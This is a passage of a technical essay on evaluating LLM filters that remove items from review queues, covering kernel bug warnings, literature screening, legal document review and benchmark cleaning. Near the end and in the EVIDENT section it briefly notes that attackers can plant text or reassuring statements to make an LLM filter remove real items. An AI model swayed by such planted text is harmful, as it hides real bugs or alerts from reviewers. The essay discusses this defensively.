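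SUPG has to score the whole collection before the strong model can start, which is impractical with millions of records. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) presents a method that processes records in batches, adjusts both thresholds as labels accumulate, and aims for a precision target as well as a recall target. That would suit a queue that receives new items all day.

### When the queue changes

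All of these guarantees depend on new items resembling the ones used to set the threshold. But the conformal guarantee on wrong removals still holds if the number of false alarms doubles and the real items stay the same, because the designer set the threshold using only real items. In that case, a smaller share of the items left after filtering will be real.

The guarantee can fail if the mix of real items changes. Suppose 90% of real bugs are easy to recognise, and the filter removes 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The overall rate of loss is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. If the share of hard bugs rises to 40%, the rate becomes 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30%, or 13.2%, with the same model and threshold.

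Even before the change, the filter was losing nearly a third of the hard bugs, which the average did not show. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes setting a separate threshold for each group to fix this. If the wrong-removal rate is at most 5% in every group, it is at most 5% in any mixture of them. The software must be able to recognise the groups without knowing which items are real, for example by programming language or type of warning. Each group also needs at least 19 known real items for a 5% target, so the software should keep everything in a new or rare group until the designer has collected enough.

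Separate thresholds don't help if the items within a group change. An attacker who learns what the filter removes can write items that score as worthless. The scores can also shift when a company updates its model or the designer edits the prompt. After either change, the designer should rescore the known real items and set a new threshold.

Hou and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the scores, which requires no new labels because the cheap model already scores every record. This could reveal a model update or a new source of items, but it may miss the change in the bug example. In a queue of 1,000 warnings with 50 real bugs, the number of hard bugs would rise from 5 to 20. That would affect only 15 of the 1,000 scores, too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

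Designers therefore need new labels from time to time, and these must include a random sample of the items that the model marked for removal. If readers label only the items the filter kept, every real item they find will have scored below the threshold, so the filter will appear to have made no wrong removals. A designer who trusted this result would lower the threshold and lose more real items.

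## Requiring evidence before an item is removed

A removal threshold limits how many real items a filter loses on average, but it doesn't show whether any particular removal is right. A designer can also require evidence for each removal and have software check it, so that an item is removed only if its evidence passes the check. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on code warnings, because an analyser can sometimes prove that a warning is false.

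### Confirming a bug and dismissing one

A single run that triggers a bug is enough to confirm a warning about it, but dismissing the warning means claiming that no input or sequence of steps will ever trigger the bug. A single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, so a tester who tries a billion of them without a crash has not shown that the warning is false.

An LLM that dismisses a warning usually gives a plausible reason, but a plausible reason doesn't prove that the warning is false. For the Android audio driver bug, the LLM would cite the check that rejects any count above 16. That check works for ordinary inputs, but an attacker would choose a negative count, which passes the check and then turns into a positive one.

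Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, observe that LLMs often take a check as a sign that code is safe, without working out whether the check is effective. This is often a good guess, since checked code usually is safer, but it can be wrong. In their example, a function limits a number to the size of an array only if a certain configuration option is on. The same habit may help explain why false assurances misled the models that Liu and Gao tested.

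People who read the model's reasons may still miss its wrong exclusions. *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review* reports that GPT-4 gave a reasonable justification for excluding the one article it was found to have wrongly excluded from a review of opioid policy, and that the error was subtle.

### How EVIDENT works

Li and colleagues designed EVIDENT so that Frama-C/Eva, a *sound* static analyser, decides whether a warning is false, and the LLM never does. Eva tracks every value a variable could have, so if it finds no way for an error to occur, the program it analysed does not contain that error. It often also tracks values the variable could not have, which can cause false alarms but can't hide a bug.

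Eva is too slow to analyse the whole Linux kernel this precisely. Analysers that can handle the kernel use rougher approximations, so they produce many false alarms. But a small part of the program is often enough to tell whether a warning is correct. For example, if a check limits an array index just before the program uses it, it doesn't matter how the program calculated the index.

A driver function can't run by itself because the kernel normally creates and connects the objects it uses. The LLM therefore writes a *harness*, a small C program that sets up these objects and calls the real driver code. The LLM can look up definitions in the kernel source while writing it.

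The weakness of this approach is that Eva analyses the harness instead of the original program. The table shows the audio driver's count in two possible harnesses. The array's slots are numbered 0 to 15.

| Step | Harness allows any 64-bit count | Harness allows only 0 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Count supplied by the user | −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1 | 0 to 16 |
| After the check rejects counts above 16 | −2⁶³ to 16 | 0 to 16 |
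| After truncation to 32 bits | Any 32-bit number | 0 to 16 |
| Can the loop write past slot 15? | Yes | No |
| Result | The warning stays | The filter removes a real bug |

Eva's analysis is correct in both cases. In the right-hand column, the LLM has written its false assumption into the harness as a normal-looking range of 0 to 16, which excludes the attack. But an assumption in code is easier to check than one in an explanation.

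EVIDENT therefore requires the harness to give each numeric input the full range that its type allows. The LLM decides where the inputs go but not what values they can take. Three checks then look for other ways in which the harness could hide a bug:

- **Input range.** The harness must not narrow an input before the driver code starts. In one case, the LLM gave an index its full range but then added a line that stopped the program if the index was too large.
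- **Sink reachability.** Eva must reach the operation that the warning is about (the "sink"). One harness contained an object with the wrong layout, so the analysis broke off early. Eva reported no error at the sink because it never got there.
- **Path reachability.** The analysis must not skip part of the route that the original analyser reported. One harness left out a function that the driver was supposed to call, and the driver took a fallback route to the same sink.

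If a check fails, the LLM gets the result and can repair the harness. EVIDENT removes a warning only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the error. Otherwise the warning stays, including when Eva runs out of time or the LLM can't produce an acceptable harness.

The harness can also start close to the sink and skip the functions that would normally run first. Some of those functions may reject bad inputs, so Eva may analyze inputs that could never reach the sink in the real program. This can leave a false alarm in the queue, but it can't cause a real bug to be removed.

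One false alarm concerned a function that copies up to 18 pairs of numbers into two arrays with 18 slots each. GPT-5.4 mini, working in the LLM filter BugLens, identified the need to compare the limit with the size of the arrays but never finished the comparison, so it kept the warning. When the same model wrote a harness for EVIDENT, compiling the code supplied both numbers, and Eva ruled out the error.

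### Results on 200 kernel warnings

Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with two approaches that leave the decision to the LLM. BugLens guides the model through fixed steps: find the conditions for reaching the suspicious operation, collect the checks on the data, work out what each check does, and decide. The coding agent Codex could search the kernel source freely. All three used GPT-5.5 on the same 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms.

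| System | False alarms removed | Bugs removed | Recall | Workload saved | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 100% | 51% | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 65% | 71% | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 55% | 71% | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 73% | 67% | 76.0% |

EVIDENT is the least accurate of the four filters, but it is the best one if missing a bug is at least twice as bad as reading a false alarm. BugLens removed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT but also 14 more bugs, so EVIDENT is better if missing a bug is more than about 1.8 times as bad as reading a false alarm. EVIDENT beats the cautious version of Codex if the ratio is more than about 1.9. A memory error in a phone's kernel can let an attacker crash the phone or even take control of it, which is surely more than twice as bad as reading a false alarm.

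A reviewer who sees only the filtered queue would not notice that BugLens has lost more than a third of the bugs. EVIDENT leaves 98 warnings, 41% of them real, and BugLens leaves 59, 44% of them real, so BugLens looks slightly better. Li, Pei and colleagues report that BugLens raised the real share from 10% to 72% in its original test, but this figure also doesn't count any real bugs the filter removed. However, BugLens kept four warnings about real bugs that people had wrongly dismissed, so an LLM's decisions are not always worse than a human reviewer's.

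When told to avoid missing bugs, Codex kept seven more real bugs and only one more false alarm. That tradeoff makes the instruction worth including in any filter, but Codex still removed more than a quarter of the real bugs.

EVIDENT also removed no bugs with three other models. It removed 98 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini, while BugLens lost 14, 17 and 4 bugs with the same models. GPT-5.4 mini often failed to write an acceptable harness and left 47 warnings unresolved, compared with one for GPT-5.5. In this test, EVIDENT removed fewer false alarms with a weaker model, but still no bugs. Six of the warnings left unresolved with the three other models were about real bugs, and in all six cases the harness had failed a check.

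Letting a model explore more code does not reliably prevent wrong removals. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested coding agents on 50 CodeQL warnings about open-source Java projects. With GPT-5, the agent OpenHands dismissed 93.3% of the false alarms, but the published percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities it judged. With DeepSeek Chat, it dismissed none of 19 real vulnerabilities but only 12 of 31 false alarms. Both models date from 2025, and one person labelled nearly all of the warnings, so the exact numbers matter less than the large difference between the models.

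### Which restrictions make the difference

To find out which parts of EVIDENT prevent wrong removals, Li and colleagues ran versions that gave GPT-5.5 more control.

| Who chooses the input values? | Are the checks on? | Who decides? | False alarms removed | Bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLM | No | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Nobody (full range) | No | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Nobody (full range) | Yes | LLM | 98 | 4 |
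| Nobody (full range) | Yes | Eva | 102 | 0 |

Most of the benefit came from not letting the LLM choose the input values, which saved eight of the nine bugs. The checks caught the faulty harness that had hidden the ninth. One bug is little evidence of how much the checks help in general, but the checks also led to repairs that let Eva remove three more false alarms.

In the version where the LLM decided, GPT-5.5 saw the warning, the harness, Eva's results and the kernel source. It removed four bugs that Eva had kept. In three cases, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers, and in the fourth, it dismissed Eva's alarm because it judged the operation safe. It also removed four fewer false alarms than Eva did. A difference of four bugs could be chance, but nothing here suggests that the LLM's judgement adds anything once the analyser has given a result.

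Better function models could help EVIDENT remove more false alarms and save reviewers more work without giving the LLM more control. Li and colleagues examined the 58 false alarms that remained with GPT-5.5. In 22 cases, Eva was not precise enough to rule out the error, and in 21, the harness used simplified versions of functions that left out important limits. Nine harnesses skipped a check that an earlier function would have made, and four contained badly built objects.

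### Limits of the evidence for EVIDENT

Losing none of 40 bugs is compatible with a true wrong-removal rate of up to 7.2%, even if the bugs are independent. They probably aren't, because 39 of them came from a single analyser, SUTURE, and all 39 were in two groups of drivers, one for sound and one for a common type of hardware connection. Repeating the test with four LLMs doesn't make the sample larger, because each LLM was tested on the same 40 bugs.

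Li and colleagues also developed the three checks on the same 200 warnings. They used harnesses from a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and did not change the checks once the evaluation began. This reduces the risk that the checks fit one model's mistakes, but they may still fit this set of warnings. A test on new warnings would be more convincing.

The labels could be wrong too. They come from earlier papers and further manual checks, and human reviewers had once overlooked the audio driver bug. If a real bug is still labelled as a false alarm, removing it counts as a success.

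Passing the checks does not prove that a harness preserves every bug. The input check covers the range of each number but not more complicated relationships between numbers. For example, a harness might stop unless a length and a buffer size are equal. Each could still take any value, but the harness could miss a bug that occurs only when they differ. Li and colleagues also assume that the LLM is trying to follow its instructions. An attacker who can plant text in the source code might get the LLM to write a misleading harness.

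Model calls for one attempt at a warning cost about 50 cents, compared with $1.20 for Codex. Eva takes longer, averaging about 10 minutes per warning, so all 200 would take about 33 hours one after another. That is about as long as a Tencent reviewer spends on a single reading, but computers can process many warnings in parallel. Development probably takes more effort than running the system, since EVIDENT's core has about 18,800 lines of code and a designer would have to adapt parts of it to any other kind of software.

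### The Tencent results

The study of 433 warnings at Tencent seems to contradict these results. Du and colleagues conclude that LLM4PFA, a hybrid of an LLM and conventional program analysis, eliminated 94% to 98% of false alarms "while maintaining high recall". The table gives the recall for each model, along with results for LLM4SA, which shows the LLM the warning and the surrounding code and lets it decide. The last column is calculated from the recall.

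| Method | Model | False alarms removed | Recall | Bugs removed, out of 105 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% | 13 |
| LLM4PFA | DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% | 15 |
| LLM4PFA | Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% | 22 |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 98% | 75% | 26 |
| LLM4SA | DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 86% | 15 |
| LLM4SA | GPT-4o | 84% | 84% | 17 |
| LLM4SA | Claude Opus 4 | 89% | 72% | 29 |
| LLM4SA | Qwen-3-Coder | 96% | 65% | 37 |

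LLM4PFA lost between an eighth and a quarter of the bugs. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this falls short of the 90% recall companies expect and that people still need to do some of the reviewing. Both studies therefore find that filters of this kind lose a substantial share of real bugs, and they differ mainly in which result they emphasise.

LLM4PFA loses bugs even though it uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, describe how it works:

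1. Ordinary program analysis finds the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the reported error.
2. The LLM works out which values the variables and function results in those conditions can have.
3. The LLM translates the conditions and values into a query for the solver.
4. If the solver finds that the conditions can't all hold, LLM4PFA removes the warning.

The solver's answer is only as reliable as the ranges it receives. The prompt tells the LLM to consider what functions do "based on their names", so the LLM could assume that a function called "check_length" performs a working check when it doesn't. LLM4PFA resembles the version of EVIDENT in which the LLM chose the input values and nothing checked the harness. That version lost 9 of 40 bugs, or 23%, which is within LLM4PFA's range at Tencent, though the warnings differed too much for the match to mean much.

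In its original test on 364 warnings about open-source software, LLM4PFA missed only 3 of 45 bugs. Du and colleagues attribute one of the misses to a wrongly extracted condition. A cruder version kept that bug because its solver step failed, and a failed step left the warning in place. All 45 were null-pointer bugs, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. LLM4PFA's best results for removing false alarms, 86% and 96%, come from two other types of warning that included no real bugs, so those results don't show whether it would have kept any.

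The remaining difference is that LLM4PFA removed nearly all of Tencent's false alarms, while EVIDENT removed at most 64% of those in the kernel, partly because it requires stronger evidence. The Tencent warnings were probably also easier, since most involved short pieces of code, according to Du and colleagues, while driver warnings often depend on distant parts of the kernel. Neither study ran the other's system, so these effects can't be separated.

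Whether Tencent should use LLM4PFA depends on what happens to the warnings it rejects. When LLM4PFA used Claude Opus 4, 96% of its removals were correct. If missing a bug adds two working days, as in the earlier example, a removal has to be at least 98% likely to be correct, so it would be better for people to read every warning. But Tencent's reviewers work in two rounds, and Du and colleagues suggest that an LLM could take over one of them. If it took over the second round, Tencent would miss a bug only if a person and the model both dismissed it.

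Du and colleagues report that the model's explanations also cut the time a reviewer needed for a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3, and that even partly inaccurate explanations helped. The time saved is worthwhile only if reviewers still notice when an explanation is wrong, which the audio driver example shows can be hard.

Tencent might not be able to use EVIDENT as it stands, because EVIDENT has to compile the code around each warning, while Tencent's analyser works without compiling anything. Du and colleagues left another method out of their comparison because it depends on CodeQL, which needs code that compiles in full.

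### Rules that people can review

An LLM can also propose changes to the analyser's rules instead of judging warnings one at a time. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) studies why CodeQL raised false alarms in Java projects and rewrites its queries to reduce them. The new queries removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept 7 of 8 real vulnerabilities. The paper also looks at whether LLM agents can adapt such changes to a particular project.

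Developers can read a changed query, run it on all the bugs they know about and undo it if it causes trouble. The query also gives the same result every time. However, a mistake in it affects every similar warning from then on. Eight vulnerabilities are far too few to show that such mistakes are rare, since losing one of eight is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 47%.

### Quoted passages as evidence

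No analyser can prove that a medical study is irrelevant or that a complaint is unfounded. For items like these, the most practical evidence is often a passage quoted from the item, because software can check that the item contains it.

Quotes are better evidence for some removals than for others. A study usually has to meet every criterion to belong in a review, so a single clear failure is enough to exclude it. If the review covers only human patients, a quote from the abstract showing that the researchers treated rats justifies removing the study. A quote is much weaker evidence for removing a code warning. A model could quote the check in the audio driver accurately even though the bug is still there.

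*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes strict rules for quotes, which code applies after the models have answered. A quote must appear in the cited passage as one continuous piece, at least two words and eight characters long. The code ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks. It drops any assertion without a valid quote, and no model can override this.

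*MEvince* (2026) identifies attack techniques in reports about malware. If its model accepts a technique without a valid citation, the software changes the answer to "abstain" and records what was missing. A remove-only filter could do the same when the model answers "remove" without a valid citation, which would leave the item in the queue.

The matching rule affects how much work the filter saves. For *TenetBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow professional codes of ethics, an LLM judge had to quote the part of an answer that broke a rule. The outcomes for its 1,343 quotes were:

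| Result | Quotes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact match | 837 | 62% |
| Match once formatting symbols are ignored | 288 | 21% |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 10% |
| Not in the text | 85 | 6% |

Suppose the model proposes removing 762 of the 1,000 items in the example queue, and its quotes fail at these rates. If the software accepts only exact matches, 475 removals go through, and the workload saved falls from 76% to about 47%. If it ignores differences in formatting, 638 go through, saving about 64%. Ignoring formatting seems safe, but accepting shortened quotes is riskier because a model could leave out the word "not".

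Adding such a check to existing answers can't lower recall, because the check can only block removals. But it may not raise recall much, since a genuine quote can fail to support the conclusion. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can back up clinical claims with quotes from guidelines, uses another LLM to judge separately whether each quote supports its claim. The judge may use only the quote as evidence, and if it is unsure between two verdicts, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim. A filter that followed this rule would keep an item when the judge was unsure whether the quote justified removing it. The judge can still make mistakes, so a designer should test it on real items paired with genuine but misleading quotes.

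A quote requirement also stops a filter from removing an item just because it doesn't mention something. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes an LLM that excluded a paper on estimating software project effort because the paper's title and abstract did not mention expert judgement. Human reviewers kept the paper because the full text might mention it. The LLM could not have quoted a sentence showing that the paper ignored expert judgement. The same requirement would probably have protected the Veterans Affairs contract for ceiling lifts, which a model classed as unnecessary after entering "not found" in every field.

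*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) takes a similar approach to full texts. If the LLM finds too little evidence that a study meets a criterion, the system can lower the study's score or mark it as uncertain instead of excluding it outright. It also logs the relevant passages and scores so a person can trace its decisions.

The drawback is that many worthless items don't contain a sentence that rules them out. An abstract about bridge construction won't include a statement that it isn't about diabetes. The designer can let the model quote a passage that shows the actual subject, but the model must then judge whether the quote justifies removal. That judgement is easy for bridges and diabetes but much harder for two closely related diseases.

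Sometimes software can check the reason for a removal without a quote. If a model marks a search result as a duplicate, code can compare the two records' ID numbers. If the model dismisses a security alert as planned maintenance, code can look for a maintenance record for the same machine, account and time. That record has to come from a system that an attacker can't edit. If there is no match, the alert stays.

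## Auditing the removed items

People who use a filter see its wrong keeps every day but almost never see its wrong removals. In the example queue of 1,000 items, the filter leaves 190 worthless items for people to read and removes 2 real ones. Suppose a queue like this arrives every week, readers complain about one in ten of the worthless items, and someone eventually discovers one in a hundred of the real items removed. The designer then hears about 19 wrong keeps a week and about one wrong removal a year.

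A designer who relies on complaints will keep making the filter remove more, even if the 2 lost items do more harm than the 190 worthless ones. It can also be hard to trace a loss back to the filter. When a program crashes, the team that repairs it may not check whether an analyser had warned about the bug and the filter had removed the warning. Somebody has to read some of the removed items to find the wrong removals.

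### The elusion test

Lawyers have a standard way to audit removed items. In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and law firms use software to narrow down collections that can contain millions of documents. The other side can't see what the software left out, so it has good reason to worry that relevant documents are missing. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case over a neck-worn cooling fan in which the two sides disagreed about whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. An order then required the plaintiff to redo part of the work and run an *elusion test*.

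Elusion is the share of the removed pile that is real. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of *n* items from the *N* items in the removed pile.
2. Have a qualified person judge each one, and count the real items, *x*.
3. Estimate the number of real items lost as *N* × *x* / *n*.
4. Divide the number of real items kept by the number kept plus the number lost. The result is the recall.

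Suppose a filter removes 100,000 documents, and a lawyer who reads 1,500 of them finds 3 relevant ones. That is 0.2%, so the filter has probably lost about 200 relevant documents. If it kept 2,000 relevant ones, its recall is 2,000 / 2,200, or about 91%.

Three is a small number, so this estimate is rough. The two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 580 lost documents, which puts recall between 77% and 98%. The table shows what other results would mean for the same filter.

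| Relevant documents in the sample of 1,500 | Estimated number lost | Estimated recall | Lower limit on recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 89% |
| 1 | 67 | 97% | 84% |
| 3 | 200 | 91% | 77% |
| 10 | 667 | 75% | 62% |

Reading four times as many documents and finding 12 relevant ones in 6,000 would give the same estimate of 91% but raise the lower limit to 85%.

Low elusion does not guarantee high recall. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. A review keeps 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant, and rejects the other 900,000. Only 5% of the rejected documents are relevant, but that is 45,000 documents, so the review has missed 45% of the relevant ones.

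In another of their examples, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and a sample of 1,500 rejected documents contains 10 relevant ones. Elusion is 0.67% and recall is about 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%. The interval would be wider if it included the error in the figure of 10,000, which comes from an earlier sample. A designer can avoid that error by counting the real items among those the filter kept, since people read those anyway.

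A small queue rarely has enough removed items for a useful test. In the example queue, someone who checks 150 of the 762 removed items has a 64% chance of finding neither of the 2 real ones. Over ten such queues, the filter removes 7,620 items, and a sample of 1,500 would contain about 4 of the 20 real ones. The recall estimate would then be 96%, with a lower limit of about 90%. Pooling the samples makes sense only if the filter and the queue change little over the ten weeks.

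Some systems don't list what they leave out. Annotators for *ABCD-LINK* (2025) judged only the software's suggested links between related passages, so they could not tell how many links it had missed. To find out, the researchers labelled every link in about a tenth of two datasets. This takes more work per item than an elusion test, but it doesn't require a list of removed items.

### An LLM review of 45,004 documents

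In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test of Relativity's LLM tool, aiR for Review, on 45,004 documents from the drug company Mallinckrodt. Relativity employs Ahmadia and two of the co-authors. A document was relevant if it contained evidence that Mallinckrodt had followed, broken or recklessly ignored federal rules on selling controlled drugs. Redgrave compared the tool with *active learning*, in which older software ranks the documents and learns from human reviewers as they work. In *Results Are In*, on Relativity's website, Robert Keeling of Redgrave writes that the LLM review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the active learning review took a team of 24 people 1,123 hours.

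An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without knowing how either method had classified them, and found 73 relevant. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| | LLM tool | Active learning with human reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documents kept, out of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Relevant documents kept, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
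| Relevant documents among those removed | 9 of 776 | 26 of 880 |
| Elusion | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Barely 1% of the documents the LLM removed were relevant, but they made up 12% of all the relevant ones. Across the whole collection, that comes to about 400 relevant documents removed. The result comes from a single, well-known case, so the LLM may have learned about it in training.

The active-learning software's own elusion test reported a recall of 100%. Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs on document review, discusses the discrepancy in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. The test sampled only documents that the software had never shown to the reviewers, and found none that were relevant. It did not cover the many relevant documents that the reviewers had seen and rejected.

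Forrest gives a made-up example in which sampling only the unread documents gives an estimated recall of 76%, while adding samples of the reviewers' decisions lowers the estimate to 37%. He cites a 2024 study in which tests that sampled only the unread documents overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in several cases. US judges in lawsuits about Uber and insulin prices have refused to accept a sample of the unread documents on its own.

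The same mistake is possible with an LLM filter. If the filter passes 238 items to a reader, and the reader wrongly dismisses some of the real ones, a sample of the 762 items the filter removed will not include those items. To measure how many real items the whole process loses, the auditor has to sample from all the removed items, whether software or a person removed them.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the LLM did not clearly beat an older method, active learning. Human reviewers made the final decisions in one process but not in the other. If they had made them in both, recall would be 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the LLM. If they had made them in neither, it would be 97% and 88%. However, active learning on its own kept about three quarters of the documents, so the LLM saved far more reading. Another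 older method, trained on 2,000 documents judged by the reviewers, did about as well as the LLM and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer once the documents had been prepared.

### Errors by the auditor

The reviewers rejected as irrelevant 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers accepted. An elusion test done by the reviewers could therefore produce a very different result from one done by the expert.

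After the blind review, the expert also looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the LLM had kept, with the LLM's reasons in front of him. He changed ten of them to relevant and, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, another six to borderline. If the changes to relevant were correct, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, the same share as the LLM. But the LLM's reasons may have persuaded him to accept documents that weren't relevant. Cameron notes that no second expert checked the changes, and that nobody tested whether the LLM's reasons could also have persuaded him to reject documents he had called relevant.

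Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, in which auditors first judge the sample blind, then review each conflict with the original classification and log any change of mind. The log lets the designer calculate elusion from both the blind and the revised judgments. But where a wrong removal matters a lot, it would be better to give the disputed items to another person who sees neither the verdicts nor the reasons.

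An auditor who knows that every item was removed will expect to find nothing relevant, so the designer should mix in some items that the filter kept. Adding items already known to be relevant also helps, because it shows how many the auditor misses. If the auditor recognises only 18 of 20 such items, the 3 relevant documents found in the earlier sample probably represent about 3.3 (3 / 0.9), and the estimated loss rises from 200 documents to about 220.

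### Which items are lost

A filter that loses 5% of the real items at random does less harm than one that always loses the same kind. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) found a strong pattern in which items LLMs remove from grammar tests.

Each item in these tests is a *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. The test labels one sentence acceptable, and a language model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Most native speakers disagree with some of the labels, so test makers ask people to check them, which is slow and expensive. Tang and Qu examined whether LLMs could do the checking.

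About 20 people judged each of 348 English sentence pairs, and 12 people judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. A pair counted as sound if more than half of its judges chose the sentence labelled acceptable. By this standard, 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French pairs were unsound.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked every pair in two ways. With *forced choice*, the model picked the better sentence and flagged the pair if its choice did not match the label. With *rating*, it scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5 and flagged the pair if the sentence labelled acceptable did not score higher. Tang and Qu also took a majority vote of the three forced-choice answers, which made seven LLM checkers in all. For comparison, they scored groups of one, three and five human judges against the remaining judges. These are the results for English:

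| Checker | Agreement with the majority of the other judges | Unsound pairs caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% |
| LLMs, forced choice | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| LLMs, rating | 81–90% | 38–52% |

The forced-choice LLMs agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet they caught less than half as many unsound pairs as one person. Agreement, like accuracy, is misleading here because a checker that approved every pair would score about 95%. With only 19 unsound English pairs, the detection rates are imprecise, and the planned comparison between the best LLM and three people was inconclusive. The forced-choice LLMs did better on the French pairs, catching 38% to 46% of the unsound ones, compared with 50% for one person.

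Those errors are items wrongly kept. To study items wrongly removed, Tang and Qu used Gemini's ratings as their main filter and tested ten open language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on all the pairs. The models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on sound pairs that the filter flagged than on sound pairs it accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). The gap appeared in all 70 combinations of an LLM checker and a tested model.

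Removing the flagged pairs therefore raised the models' scores, on average by 5.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of pairs at random did. Of the 426 French pairs the filter removed, 341 (80%) were sound. It also left in 27 of the 112 unsound pairs. Models scored 3.4 points higher on this version of the French test than on a version filtered by the human judgements. On the English test, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, models had the same average score on both versions.

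Part of the gap exists because some pairs are hard for everyone. Sound pairs that a single human judge flagged were also 13.7 points harder for the models, and those that a majority of three judges flagged were 21.7 points harder. Measured the same way, the main filter's gap was 19.5 points, clearly larger than the single judge's gap but not the three-judge majority's. The forced-choice LLMs flagged about as many pairs as the three-judge majority did, but their gaps were larger, at about 28 to 30 points.

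Tang and Qu then fixed every prompt and criterion in advance and repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs. The gap was smaller but still clear, at 13.4 points, and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal. As in English, the LLM and human filters produced about the same average score.

The LLM checkers and the tested models probably learned from similar text, so they rate the same sentences as odd. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred a sentence about a painter's "matériaux" to one about his "médiums". All seven checkers flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models chose the sentence the judges preferred. Tang and Qu acknowledge that their data do not prove that similar training text explains this overlap.

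The order of the ten models barely changed, so the filtered test still ranks them nearly as well. But its scores overstate how well models handle grammar, because many of the hardest questions are gone. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

An elusion test could detect this kind of pattern if the auditor saves the real items found in the removed pile and compares them with real items that the filter kept, for example by length, source, topic and difficulty. Three lost items are too few to show a pattern, so the auditor should collect them over many audits.

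### Uneven removal across groups

Companies filter the web pages they use to train language models, and some of these filters have removed a far larger share of some groups' text than of others'. An early example is the filter for C4, a large collection of web pages, which dropped every page containing a word from a list of offensive terms. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues estimated that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. They used a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is very large.

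An LLM can consider how a text uses a word, so it can avoid this mistake, but it may still wrongly flag some kinds of language more often than others. Tang and Qu's main filter wrongly flagged 341 of 1,581 valid pairs in Quebec French (22%), compared with 23 of 329 in English and 50 of 718 in Dutch (both 7%). All seven LLM checkers wrongly flagged a larger share of the French pairs than of the English ones. Individual people did not find the French pairs much harder, since a single judge agreed with the others on 86% of them and on 87% of the English pairs.

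This does not prove that the LLMs are biased against Quebec French. The tests cover different points of grammar, and the French judges chose the sentence that was "well written", while the LLM rated how acceptable each sentence was as French. A better test would give the filter the same content in several dialects and check whether it treats them alike.

A random sample of the whole removed pile may contain too few items from a small group to reveal a problem there. If 5% of the removed documents are in a particular dialect, a sample of 1,500 will include about 75 of them. Even if none of those 75 is a real item, elusion in that group could still be as high as about 4%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 documents from the group, so the designer should draw a separate sample for each group that matters.

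The designer should also compare the groups' recall rather than their elusion. Suppose the filter removes 1,000 items from each of two groups, and 10 of each 1,000 are real. Elusion is 1% for both groups. But if the filter kept 490 real items from the first group and 10 from the second, its recall is 98% for the first and 50% for the second.

### Items written to mislead the filter

An item's author may cause an error deliberately by writing the item to sway the filter. A reassuring statement, like the false assurances in Liu and Gao's test, may be enough to do this without an obvious instruction.

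A random sample will probably miss a single item that someone tricked the filter into removing. If an intruder gets one alert removed and the pile holds 100,000 removed items, a sample of 1,500 has a 1.5% chance of including it. Sampling is more useful against a trick that many people use. Its advantage is that nobody can predict which items the auditor will read.

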